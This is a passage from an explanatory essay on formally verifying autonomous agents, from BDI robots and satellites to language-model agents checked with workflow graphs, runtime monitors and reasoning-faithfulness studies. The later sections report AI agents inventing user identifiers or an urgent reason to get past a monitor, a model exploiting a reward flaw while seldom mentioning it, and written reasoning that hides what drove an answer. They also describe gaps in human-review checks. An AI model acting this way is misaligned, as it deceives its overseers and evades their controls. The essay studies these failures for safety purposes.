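- The robot believes it sees a human if and only if they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is there.
- The human stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. By the checked property, it eventually believes it is in the human's square, and by the assumption about movement, it really is there. But then its sensors must detect the human, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot believes at some point that it sees the human, and because its sensors are accurate, the two are then in the same square.

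The Logics Workbench, an automatic theorem prover, confirmed this argument. The proof fails without the assumption that the human stays still, because a human who moves could always be in a different square from the robot. A more detailed model of the environment might have included this assumption without anyone noticing that the result depended on it.

### Satellites in formation

The satellite programs were a harder test, because their developers hadn't written them with verification in mind. A satellite in low Earth orbit is in contact with a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle some faults by itself. A separate program, the abstraction engine, turns the satellite's sensor readings into simple beliefs for the agent. For example, if the fuel pressure at thruster x drops below a threshold, the agent receives `broken(x)`. The team could therefore find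 the agent's possible inputs by reading the abstraction engine's code.

| Property, given the stated assumptions | Inputs that could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | Arrival and route plans, but no thruster faults | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if thruster x can always be fixed | Also faults in thruster x | 2,890 | 7 min |
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Also faults in all three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
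| The leader eventually believes its four followers are in a line | Messages from the followers | 1,381 | 18 min |
| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | Messages from the followers | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

The checks found errors that simulations and hardware tests had missed, even though the simulations included a "gremlin" agent that deliberately broke things. The team had to add plans for information that changed quickly, such as when a thruster reported a fault again just after the satellite had fixed it.

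Step 2 is slightly less cautious than it sounds. To keep the search small, the team let the satellite's inputs change only when the agent acted. This treats the agent's reasoning as instantaneous, so the model doesn't cover faults that arrive halfway through a decision.

Even explicit assumptions need checking. One is that if the satellite executes a plan for reaching its position, it will eventually believe it is there. This depends on the agent's code as well as the thrusters, because the abstraction engine supplies only `close_to(middle)` and the agent's own plan then adds `in_position(middle)`. If the programmer had forgotten that step, the assumption would be false whenever the satellite executed its plan, and the property would hold vacuously. It would be better to assume only that `close_to(middle)` arrives and use the checker to establish the rest.

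The formula for one of the leader's properties contains a mistake. The property is meant to be that the leader never believes it has assigned a follower to two positions at once, but the published formula uses "and" where it should use "or". It requires only that if the follower's position is on the left, it isn't *both* in the middle and on the right, so a leader that assigned the same follower to the left and the middle would pass.

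### Cruise control and the safe distance

The cruise control case combines two kinds of proof. Other researchers had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars following certain rules never collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that follows those rules while also trying to drive at the speed limit. They then proved with AJPF that it accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front:

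```
□( A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe) )
```

They also proved that a version for several lanes changes lane only if it believes that is safe. These proofs assume that something else calculates `safe` correctly. The following car is at position x₁ with speed v₁, and the car in front is at x₂ with speed v₂. In the worst case, the following car accelerates at its maximum rate A for the whole reaction time ε and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes as hard as possible, at B. The following car stops behind the other if:

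```
x₁ + v₁²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv₁)  <  x₂ + v₂²/2B
```

The version that Dennis and colleagues print leaves out εv₁, the distance the following car covers during the reaction time at its original speed, probably because of a misprint. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = B = 8 and a reaction time of one second, the correct formula requires a gap of about 39 metres, while the printed one requires 1.25 metres. An agent that received `safe` from the wrong formula would still pass the AJPF check, because it would believe it was safe every time it accelerated.

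### What □B¬bad leaves out

Dennis and colleagues propose checking `□ B ¬bad` (the agent always believes that `bad` is false) instead of `□ ¬bad` (`bad` is always false). If the agent's beliefs are wrong, `□ B ¬bad` can hold even when `bad` is true.

It also differs from `□ ¬B bad`, which, as noted earlier, an agent with no sensors satisfies. The agent must always have a reassuring belief to satisfy `□ B ¬bad`, but it only has to lack an alarming one to satisfy `□ ¬B bad`. Suppose that "bad" means a cleaning robot is on the stairs:

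| Robot | `□ ¬bad` | `□ B ¬bad` | `□ ¬B bad` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its sensor is accurate, and it stays off the stairs | true | true | true |
| Its sensor always reports that it is off the stairs, and it falls down them | false | true | true |
| It has no stair sensor, and it stays off the stairs | true | false | true |
| It has no stair sensor, and it falls down the stairs | false | false | true |
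| Its two sensors always disagree, and it stays off the stairs | true | true | false |

The robot with two sensors is possible because a belief base can contain contradictory beliefs.

None of the published cases proves a property of exactly the form `□ B ¬bad`. The cruise control property is more useful, because it requires a particular belief at the moment when the agent does something dangerous. It can also lead to a conclusion about the world if somebody establishes that the belief is accurate:

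```
Checked:     □( A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe) )
Assumed:     □( B(car, safe) → safe )
Conclusion:  □( A(car, accelerate) → safe )
```

The assumption is strong. If a sensor is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings in a row are correct is only about 13%. Dennis and colleagues therefore wanted to extend their method to probabilities, so that they could prove how often the agent would avoid a bad state given how often its sensors were right.

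### The cost of trying every combination

Suppose an agent has *m* possible percepts, each of which may arrive at any one of *n* steps or never, and stays once it has arrived. Each percept then has *n* + 1 possible histories, so the number of cases is:

```
(n + 1)^m
```

Over three steps, two percepts give 4² = 16 cases and ten give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. If percepts can also disappear, any subset of them may be present at each step, so the number of cases is 2^(percepts × steps), which is 64 for two percepts and over a billion for ten. The checker may have less work because different histories can lead to the same state, but the satellite team still had to leave out two of the three thrusters when checking one property.

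A team can reduce the number of cases by ruling out combinations of percepts it considers impossible. The cruise control agent has four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. These can combine in 16 ways each time the agent checks its surroundings. If the team assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once, 12 combinations remain.

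In one experiment from the *Verifying autonomous systems* keynote, the researchers also assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. This cut the check from 4,906 states and 32 minutes to 1,677 states and 8 minutes. They then removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated dangerously. The faulty program failed when they checked all combinations, but passed when they checked only those allowed by the assumption, because these excluded the dangerous acceleration that would have exposed the fault.

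*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a safeguard against wrong assumptions about the environment. The researchers write their assumptions once, in a small purpose-built language. Software turns them into both the environment model for AJPF and a runtime monitor, a program that checks the real percepts and reports any that break the assumptions. When they ran the faulty cruise control in a motorway simulation, the monitor detected that the driver had accelerated when it wasn't safe.

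A monitor can report that the proof no longer applies, but it doesn't make the car safe. The designers still have to decide whether to alert a person, switch to a fail-safe mode or just record the problem. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue more generally for connecting evidence gathered before deployment with evidence gathered while a system runs, since separate arguments can't adapt when the system or its surroundings change.

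### Combining proofs about separate agents

An agent's environment includes other agents. One way to check a group is to run all its programs in one model. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes how AJPF does this. At each step, a scheduler lists the agents that are awake, and the checker tries running each of them next. The number of possible orders grows quickly, so checking the agents separately and combining the results usually takes less computation.

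Suppose agent A has to get agent B to do something. The argument needs three statements:

```
(1)  ◇ sent                     A eventually sends a request.
(2)  □( sent → ◇ received )     Requests that A sends reach B.
(3)  □( received → ◇ done )     B acts on requests it receives.
```

By (1), A sends the request at some moment. Since (2) applies at every moment, B receives the request then or later. Since (3) also applies at every moment, B acts when it receives the request or later. Therefore `◇ done` is true. If (2) and (3) lacked the "always", they would apply only at the start of the run, but A might send its request later.

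Dennis and colleagues used this argument for the rescue robots. They proved separately that the searcher sends a message if it believes it has found somebody, and that the lifter frees the person if it receives such a message. Assuming that messages arrive, they deduced that once the searcher believes it has found somebody, the lifter will eventually believe that person is free. In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. This required a further assumption, because nothing in the program can guarantee that the rubble will run out.

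The parts don't all have to be agents. The keynote describes a rescue rover with one agent that carries out plans, another that chooses goals, and an ordinary route planner. To show that the rover goes to its charger when its battery is low, the researchers needed three results:

- The plan agent tells the goal agent when it believes the battery is low, and follows the route to the charger once it has one.
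- The goal agent makes the charger its target when it believes the rover needs charging.
- Every route that the planner suggests includes the current target.

They could verify the agents with AJPF and the route planner with Event-B, a method for proving properties of system models. The combined result still depends on the battery monitor, which has to report a low charge before any of this can start.

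*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents an algorithm for calculating what one part of a system requires of another. It uses the standard rule that if part M₁ meets a requirement whenever an assumption holds, and part M₂ always makes that assumption true, then the two parts together meet the requirement. The algorithm finds the weakest assumption that is enough for M₁, which is the one that restricts M₂ least. If M₂ contains a neural network that is too hard to verify, a monitor can instead check the network's outputs for violations of the assumption.

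### When separate proofs don't combine

Statement (3) is reasonable for the lifter, whose job is to free people, but many agents are allowed to refuse requests. For such an agent, the strongest property a correct program satisfies may be:

```
(3′)  □( received → ◇( done ∨ refused ) )
```

Together with (1) and (2), this proves only that B eventually acts or refuses. Restoring the original conclusion requires specifying when B must accept and proving that this condition holds when B considers the request. As with the fractal agent, the condition might be that B is idle.

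Having A repeat its request may not help, because B could be idle infinitely often and still be busy every time it considers one of A's requests. The proof needs the stronger assumption that B is idle at least once when it considers a request from A.

Circular assumptions can also break a proof. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each is programmed to let the other go first. A team could correctly prove that each robot will go through if the other eventually does. Both results are true even if the robots stand at the doorway forever, so together they don't prove that either robot will go through. The argument about A and B avoids this problem because A sends its request without waiting for B.

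A group can fail even if every agent follows a rule that works well by itself. Fisher and Dennis, in the lecture slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, quote two rules for aircraft and note that they can conflict. Aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right, while an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Suppose two unmanned aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, one flying north and the other south. If the northbound aircraft follows the head-on rule and turns right, and the southbound one follows the aerodrome rule and turns left, both turn east and may collide. Each aircraft could still pass a check against the rule it follows. The requirement has to specify which rule takes priority, and both aircraft have to use the same order.

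### What agents know about one another

Some requirements concern what one agent knows about another, which AJPF's property language can't express. Model checkers for epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, add an operator K for "knows". For the rescue robots, a useful requirement would be:

```
□( received → ◇ K(searcher, received) )
```

Once the lifter has received the request, the searcher must eventually know that the lifter received it. K stands for knowledge as defined earlier for interpreted systems.

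Suppose the radio can lose messages and the lifter never replies. After sending its request, the searcher has the same memory whether or not the message arrived, so it doesn't know that the lifter received it. If the lifter sends an acknowledgement and the searcher gets it, the request has arrived in every global state compatible with the searcher's memory, so the searcher knows that the lifter received it. But if the acknowledgement can also be lost, some runs still violate the requirement.

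Checking `B(searcher, received)` with AJPF would be weaker, because the searcher might add that belief as soon as it sent the message. The K operator can also be nested, as in `K(lifter, K(searcher, received))`, because it depends on which global states are possible and doesn't require either robot to store a description of the other's mind.

*Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) gives "All agents eventually know φ" as an example of a property that epistemic logic can express, where φ may itself be a statement about knowledge. MCMAS is a widely used model checker for such properties.

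### What a group of agents can bring about

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what a group can achieve together, whatever everyone else does. For example:

```
⟨⟨searcher, lifter⟩⟩ ◇ free
```

This means the two robots have a joint strategy that guarantees the person will eventually be free, whatever any other agents do. A strategy specifies what an agent does after each possible history. The formula is useful when the other agents belong to somebody else and may be uncooperative or hostile.

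The existence of a strategy doesn't mean that the robots will free anybody, because they may follow a different one. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, reduce this gap by counting only strategies that a BDI agent could produce with its plans, goals and beliefs. In their example, two players compete for a piece of gold. The agent starts at the depot, the middle of three locations, with the gold on one side and its opponent on the other. It can win by fetching the gold and bringing it back. If it has no plans for picking up gold, it can't win using the plans it has, even though winning is still physically possible.

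A developer can therefore check whether a group has the know-how to do something that is physically possible for it. If it doesn't, the agents need more plans. If it does, some choice among the available plans would work, but the interpreter might choose differently. The logic covers only single-action plans.

A realistic strategy must also rely only on information the agent has. Suppose a survivor is behind one of two doors, and a robot has time to open only one. Opening the correct door would find the survivor, but the robot can't choose that strategy if it doesn't know which door is correct. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) therefore includes in its models which states each agent can't tell apart. A realistic strategy has to prescribe the same action in states that the agent can't tell apart.

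ATL can't express some properties that matter when agents have competing aims. *MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) extends MCMAS to strategy logic, a richer language in which a formula can name strategies and assign them to particular agents. Strategy logic can express a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy.

### Checking a design or checking the program

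These logics usually apply to a design model rather than the program that will run. In MCMAS, according to *Logic Column 19* (2007), the user describes each agent by its possible local states, its actions, when it may take them, and how its state changes. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) also starts from a model. It combines ATL with knowledge, but the system must first be written in a special notation for communicating processes.

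A design model is worth checking before anybody writes the program, when a mistake in a protocol is still easy to fix. It can also cover more agents. In MCMAS-P, an extension of MCMAS, the user describes each kind of agent without fixing how many there will be. For some systems, checking a few small groups is enough to prove a property for groups of every size, although the tool can't always find a group size that is large enough for this. Agents can't join or leave during a run.

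But a correct design doesn't guarantee a correct program. The keynote *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a platoon of vehicles that follow one another automatically. AJPF could check the program that decides when a vehicle may join, but not how long joining takes. The researchers therefore built a simpler model by hand for UPPAAL, a checker that handles time. This model left out details such as what the agent does if it receives permission it hasn't requested. The timing check can't detect errors in how the program handles that case, so the team also needs the AJPF check.

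Exporting the model from AJPF would reduce the risk of a mismatch, but the export can contain only what AJPF has explored.

### Safe-ROS

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, applied several of these ideas to a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot's navigation uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular framework for connecting robot software. It relies on estimates that can be wrong, so the team left it unverified and added a small safety agent to supervise it. The safety requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The agent has a single plan, written here in the notation used for the cleaning robot:

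```
+too_close : true <- stop_moving; +stopped.
```

The team used AJPF to check this property:

```
□( B(agent, too_close) → ◇ B(agent, stopped) )
```

The agent itself adds `stopped` after issuing the command, so the property doesn't show that the wheels have stopped turning. The property also replaces "immediately" with "eventually", because AJPF can't express deadlines. At half a metre per second, the robot would cover the whole 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

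The check may have a bigger problem. The environment code printed in the paper randomly supplies `stopped` but never `too_close`. Unless another part of the model supplies `too_close`, the agent never believes it, and the property holds vacuously. The usual test for this is to check `□ ¬B(agent, too_close)`, which should fail. The plan here is short enough that a reader can see it issues the command, but the same mistake would matter much more with a larger agent.

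A separate piece of software, the orchestrator, passes movement commands from the navigation system to the wheels. After a stop request, it is supposed to replace them with commands for zero speed. The team modelled this logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the orchestrator makes this replacement. In the model, however, a stop request only sets a flag, and the orchestrator sends the zero-speed command when the next movement command arrives. The proof therefore doesn't cover what happens if the navigation system sends nothing more.

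For the robot to stop before it hits something, five things have to go right:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The laser scanner detects the obstacle, and the software supplies `too_close` | Simulation and laboratory tests |
| The agent issues a stop command | AJPF check, if the model supplies `too_close`; tests |
| The command reaches the orchestrator | Tests |
| The orchestrator replaces movement commands with zero speed | Dafny proof about a model of the Python code; tests |
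| The wheels stop in time | Tests |

In the laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. In simulation, the safety agent stepped in so often that the team adjusted the navigation settings, and it still stepped in several times afterwards. The team says its guarantees apply mainly to the agent's decisions and don't cover sensor errors, delayed messages or the safety of the whole system. The safety agent and the navigation system also shared a scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both, though the team intends to separate them in a final version.

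Stopping isn't always safe either, since the robot might stop next to a hazard. The team acknowledges that a simple hardware cut-off could do what its agent does now, but hopes to move on to responses that a cut-off can't provide, such as guiding the robot back to the door.

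## What can be checked in agents built on language models

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions and an ordinary program, the orchestrator, carries them out. In each round, the orchestrator sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions, all as text. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request such as `send_email(address, body)`. The orchestrator carries out the call before starting the next round.

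An agent built on a language model has no belief base and no plan library. An AgentSpeak interpreter checks guards against the belief base by a fixed rule, but no rule makes a language model take into account any particular sentence in its input. This holds even though the input may contain sentences that look like beliefs, such as "room 1 is dirty". Many of these agents also write a to-do list, which looks like an intention, but the model can depart from the list, whereas a BDI interpreter works through the plan on its stack.

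Of the five basic formulas in AJPF's property language, `A` (the agent did something) and `P` (something is perceptible) still make sense for agents built on language models, but `B` (belief), `G` (goal) and `I` (intention) have nothing to refer to.

### Which steps of the method survive

| Step | With a BDI program | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the meaning of the language | Build an interpreter from the operational semantics | Possible for the orchestrator's code, but not for instructions in English |
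| Load the program and its environment | Agent code, plus a model of the percepts | Workflow, tools and permissions; the language model becomes part of the environment |
| Negate the property and build an automaton | Actions, events, beliefs, goals and intentions | Mostly actions and events |
| Explore | Every reachable state of the agents | Every path the orchestrator allows, whatever the model returns |
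| Read the counterexample | Look for a fault in the program, requirement or environment model | The same, but the model might never take that path |

The second row shows the important change. Dennis and colleagues checked their agents against every combination of percepts because they couldn't predict the world. Researchers now do the same with the language model's output, which they also can't predict. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) even treats the model as an adversary that may return anything the interface accepts.

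If a safety property holds whatever the model returns, it still holds after the developer swaps in a newer model, provided that nothing else changes. Few "eventually" properties hold under the same condition. A model that may return anything may also request the same web page forever, so proving that the agent finishes its job requires some assumption about the model.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) checks the model itself, using full temporal logic, for agents built from feed-forward and recurrent neural networks. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing verification techniques as not readily applicable to large language models, and instead calculates formal bounds on the probability of a harmful output under a fixed prompt. These bounds are guarantees for that prompt, but an agent's prompt changes every time a tool returns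 a result.

### What researchers prove today

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement. The checks cover workflows, tool calls, permissions and plans. Checks made before the agent runs mostly need a finite workflow written in advance, but many agents choose their steps as they run. Model checkers can examine a written plan, though the verified systems in the survey handled only 5 to 30 actions. Monitors that check each action during the run can handle improvised plans, but they can't examine actions the model hasn't chosen yet.

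Permissions are the easiest of these to check. Metere's property requires a skill (a package of instructions and scripts for an agent) to use only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or using the network. Static analysis covers the scripts, and a gate inspects each tool call. Ten declared capabilities plus one symbol for "anything else" give 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight calls, which is few enough to test them all.

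Metere's definition needs a small correction because it counts every capability that appears in the record, including those in calls the gate blocked. An adversarial model could therefore violate the property just by attempting a forbidden call. Users need a guarantee that the system never *carries out* an undeclared call. That guarantee still wouldn't prevent an agent with permission to send email from sending the wrong email.

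Some work with "verification" in the title does not check every possible run. *AgentVerify* (2026) places the language model inside a finite-state machine and provides 23 temporal logic templates, but its evaluation examined recorded runs, where it reached 86.67% accuracy across 15 scenarios. *AgentGuard* (2025) monitors an agent's inputs and outputs, learns a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour, and checks that model while the agent runs, so its results depend on the behaviour observed so far.

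### One check in detail: a human before every email

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows written in four popular frameworks for language-model agents. The software extracts each workflow from its framework as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the model, a tool, a routing decision or a human review, and each arrow leads to a permitted next step.

Here is a variation on their email example:

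```
start → classify → route
route → draft_urgent → human_review → send → end
route → draft_normal → send
```

The property is that nobody receives an email before a person has reviewed one. In the notation used earlier, it is:

```
human_review R ¬send
```

To check it, the software deletes every human node and searches the rest of the graph from the start. If it can still reach `send`, some path avoids review. Here it can, and it returns this counterexample:

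```
start → classify → route → draft_normal → send
```

The developer can fix this by connecting `draft_normal` to `human_review`. A search that leaves out the `human_review` node now stops at the two drafts, which proves the property for every path through the graph. The proof doesn't depend on how well the model classifies emails, because the search follows both branches.

For richer rules, the software explores the graph and an automaton together, much as AJPF does. The largest such search in the evaluation had 24 combined states, compared with 16,609 for the satellite, because the graph represents everything the language model does between two steps as a single node.

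Xavier and colleagues tried the software on 18 workflows they had written to include typical mistakes. It found structural faults, such as dead ends, in five of them, and ten had no human step. It also found a missing review that did not show up in ten random runs of the same workflow. Checking the structure of an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second. These results show that the method is fast and finds planted faults. The team did not measure how common such faults are in real systems, or how often the software reports a path that could never happen.

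A pass also means less than it seems to:

- The check requires one review somewhere before `send`. If the workflow loops back after sending, later emails can go out unreviewed.
- It requires a human step, not approval. An arrow from "rejected" to `send` would pass.
- In one framework, LangGraph, the software recognises human steps by looking for "human" in the name. By that rule, a step called `humanize_draft`, in which a model makes the text sound friendlier, would count as human review.

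A more serious problem is that one of the published temporal rules allows deployment before approval. The rule, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is meant to require approval for deployments, but by the paper's definition it requires approval after one deployment and before the next.

### Contracts for steps and rules for delegation

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, like the contracts for Java methods, whereas Agentproof doesn't examine what happens inside a step. If a step needs a list of files in a certain format, Lean checks that earlier steps provide it. This catches faults that a graph of arrows between steps can't show, such as a step that refers to a field that hasn't been filled in.

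The proof relies on an assumption about the model, which in simplified notation is:

```
If pre(step) holds, the model can produce a result for which post(step) holds.
```

This assumption requires only that the agent can succeed, whereas a method's contract guarantees the postcondition every time. The proof therefore shows that the steps fit together, but not that the agent will complete them. After a run, Wang and colleagues check whether it met its postconditions, using Lean where possible and ordinary code or another language model elsewhere.

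The check still seems useful. On 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers, workflows that passed it outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94% across five models. A language model wrote the conditions from the English instructions, so a pass may partly reflect how clear those instructions were.

For several agents working together, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, offer a list of 30 properties. Sixteen concern a host agent that divides a user's request into subtasks and delegates them, and fourteen concern the life of a subtask. In their example, one agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third invests the money. Three of the properties are, in words:

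1. Every request eventually gets a response.
2. The host starts a subtask only when the subtasks it depends on are complete.
3. The host responds only after it has started every subtask.

Together, these properties rule out permanent failure, though each looks sensible on its own. Suppose the data agent fails permanently. Property 2 then forbids the host from ever starting the risk calculation, so property 3 forbids it from ever responding, which violates property 1. Unless the host draws up a new plan, even reporting the failure breaks the specification. The third property should apply only to responses that report success. A model checker would find this conflict once someone included a permanent failure in the model, which is a good reason to run one on a specification at this early stage.

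Checking what groups of these agents do is still at an early stage. Dantas and colleagues found two multi-agent verification studies for their survey, and both reduce the system to a single automaton. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a weaker check than model checking, testing each message between negotiating agents against fixed rules, because a full search would take too long in a live system.

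### Enforcing a property during the run

If a team can't prove that an agent will follow a rule, it can block actions that would break the rule. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, do this for company procedures, such as the rules for booking a business trip. One rule is that an agent must check the distance before booking:

```
¬(booked_train ∨ booked_flight) W checked_distance
```

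`W` means "weak until". Here it means that no booking may happen before the check, and that if the check never happens, no booking may happen at all. The software turns such rules into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which determines their results. It computes in advance which calls would make compliance impossible, then blocks them during the run and suggests a permitted call instead.

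The suggestions matter because an agent can get stuck if a monitor only blocks its actions. Dantas and colleagues describe one study, of two fairly small models on customer service tasks, in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the legitimate route, the agents invented user identifiers and tried again. Agent-C, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and slightly increased the share of tasks completed.

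Anand and colleagues counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. Their system raised GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate on airline tasks from 34% to 61%, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's on retail tasks only from 23% to 26%. A blocked call can't break a rule, so many of the remaining failures presumably come from agents that never finish the task, or from rules that the software interprets incorrectly.

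Misunderstood rules are a problem for every method here, since most companies write their rules in English. Anand and colleagues use several copies of a strong model to translate the manual and test the result, but they don't claim the translation is always correct. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a planning language were grammatical, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones should do better, but they can still produce grammatical translations with the wrong meaning.

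### Why most of these properties are behavioural

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) notes that most deployed frameworks let outsiders see tool calls and responses but not the model's internal reasoning. Even with full access, the grounding problem would remain, because there is no agreed rule for determining a model's beliefs from its state.

When a procedure does mention reasons, researchers usually turn the reason into a fact they can look up. In the travel example, an agent may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Anand and colleagues saw agents without the shield invent an urgent reason to get the booking through. Instead of asking the agent, their system has a separate language model read the user's request before the first call and record whether it mentions urgency. The rule depends on that record.

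This is a sensible substitute, because the company cares whether the trip is urgent rather than what the agent believes. But such a substitute doesn't always work. *AgentVerify* includes a template that forbids deceptive answers to human questions, roughly `□ ¬(human_query ∧ response_deceptive)`. The formula is simple, but checking it requires a separate way to identify deceptive responses, and whether a response is deceptive usually depends on what the agent had reason to think was true.

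### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an orchestrator can save it. Let `W(high)` mean that the reasoning mentions high pressure, with `W` now standing for "wrote". For an agent controlling the valve, the "belief first" property would become:

```
W(high) R ¬A(close)
```

A tool could check this, but the check would have the same weakness as the original. Controller T had `high` in its belief base but closed the valve because of a timer. Likewise, the pressure can appear in a model's output even though something else determined the model's choice.

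In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. This is the same kind of test as deleting `high` and rerunning controller R, because the experimenters compared the answers with and without the hint to tell whether it had made a difference.

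Researchers trained a model in environments with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

Models' stated reasoning looks much more faithful when prompts contain no planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. By their measure, models rationalised in this way on 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test catches only contradictions, so it would miss a bias that produced consistent answers.

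Written reasoning is better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple preference. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues that took several steps to decode. The models' written reasoning almost always showed the decoding, probably because they couldn't use the clue without writing out the steps.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. The studies still show why we can't define an agent's beliefs as whatever its reasoning mentions. After an accident, an investigator should read the reasoning, treat it as a lead, and rerun the case without the supposed reason.

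### The model's answers when questioned

One could also ask the agent what it believes. This works with a BDI agent because the query goes to the same belief base that the guards use. But a question to a language model is new input, and there is no guarantee that the process that produces the answer also produced the action.

A model might attack a real software project during a security exercise but, when asked separately, answer that attacking such a project would be harmful.

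If a team had defined `B(agent, harmful)` by the model's answers and used those answers to predict whether it would attack, the prediction would have been dangerously wrong. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions wouldn't establish what went wrong inside it. The model might have represented the harm during the attack and gone ahead, or the question might have brought up a consideration that played no part in the attack. The "learning" and "acting" properties separated these two faults in the valve controllers, but here there is no belief base to inspect.

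### Readings of the model's internal activity

A language model computes long lists of numbers for each piece of text it processes, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. This comes closest to inspecting a belief base because the numbers, unlike an answer the model gives later, are part of the computation that produces the action. Researchers can also alter the numbers and see whether the behaviour changes, which could help to meet Shoham's condition that a "belief" must play a role in how the machine works.

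An interpretation of a language model's internal activity that is usually right could help people choose which runs to inspect, but a proof requires one that is always right. If a tool translated some activity as "the target is a real person", a checker would need to know that this translation appears whenever the model represents the target as a real person, and only then. An AgentSpeak interpreter provides that guarantee for `dirty(room1)` because its designers wrote the rule connecting the program's internal state to the belief. For a language model, researchers have to discover the rule, and training the next model may change it.

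### Letting a BDI program make the critical decisions

None of these substitutes supports a proof about an agent's reasons, so a designer could give the important decisions to a program that does have beliefs and intentions. Safe-ROS did this for a robot whose navigation system was unverified. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) connects BDI agents to a language model so that people can talk to the agents in ordinary language.

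Suppose a language model reads the shift notes at a plant with several tanks. When an operator writes that the pressure in tank 3 is creeping up, the model supplies the belief `high(tank3)`, and this program decides what to do:

```
+high(Tank) : true <- !relieve(Tank).
+!relieve(Tank) : true <- close(Tank).
```

A team can use AJPF to check `□( B(high(tank3)) → ◇ A(close(tank3)) )`. The check allows the belief to arrive at any time or never, so the proof doesn't depend on the language model. After an accident, the record shows whether the controller closed the valve in pursuit of `relieve(tank3)` or some other goal.

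The language model could have a larger role and choose among the plans that apply. AIL takes the first applicable plan on the list by default, so the team would have to make the checker try all of them. Any safety property that passes this check holds whichever plan the model picks. A progress property could fail because the model might keep picking a plan that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal, so the program would need a limit on repeated attempts.

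The design limits the program to acting on beliefs its programmers anticipated. If the operator writes that tank 3 smells of solvent and the program has no belief for that, it does nothing, although a language model acting alone might have raised the alarm. The design also requires programmers to write the plans, and avoiding that work is much of the appeal of language models.

The proof also begins after the model has read the notes, so it doesn't cover misreadings. If the model mistakes "tank 3 was high yesterday" for a current warning, the controller closes the valve for a clear but false reason. Designers can limit the damage by restricting which beliefs the model may supply. In this system, they could let a note be enough to close a valve but require a pressure sensor reading to reopen it. This works only where one action is clearly safer than the other.

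Finally, the language model must have no other way to control the valve. If the model can also run commands on the plant's computer, it may be able to open or close the valve without the BDI program. The proof about that program would still be correct, but it would not cover those commands. Metere's kind of permission check can show that the model has no tool that reaches the valve directly.

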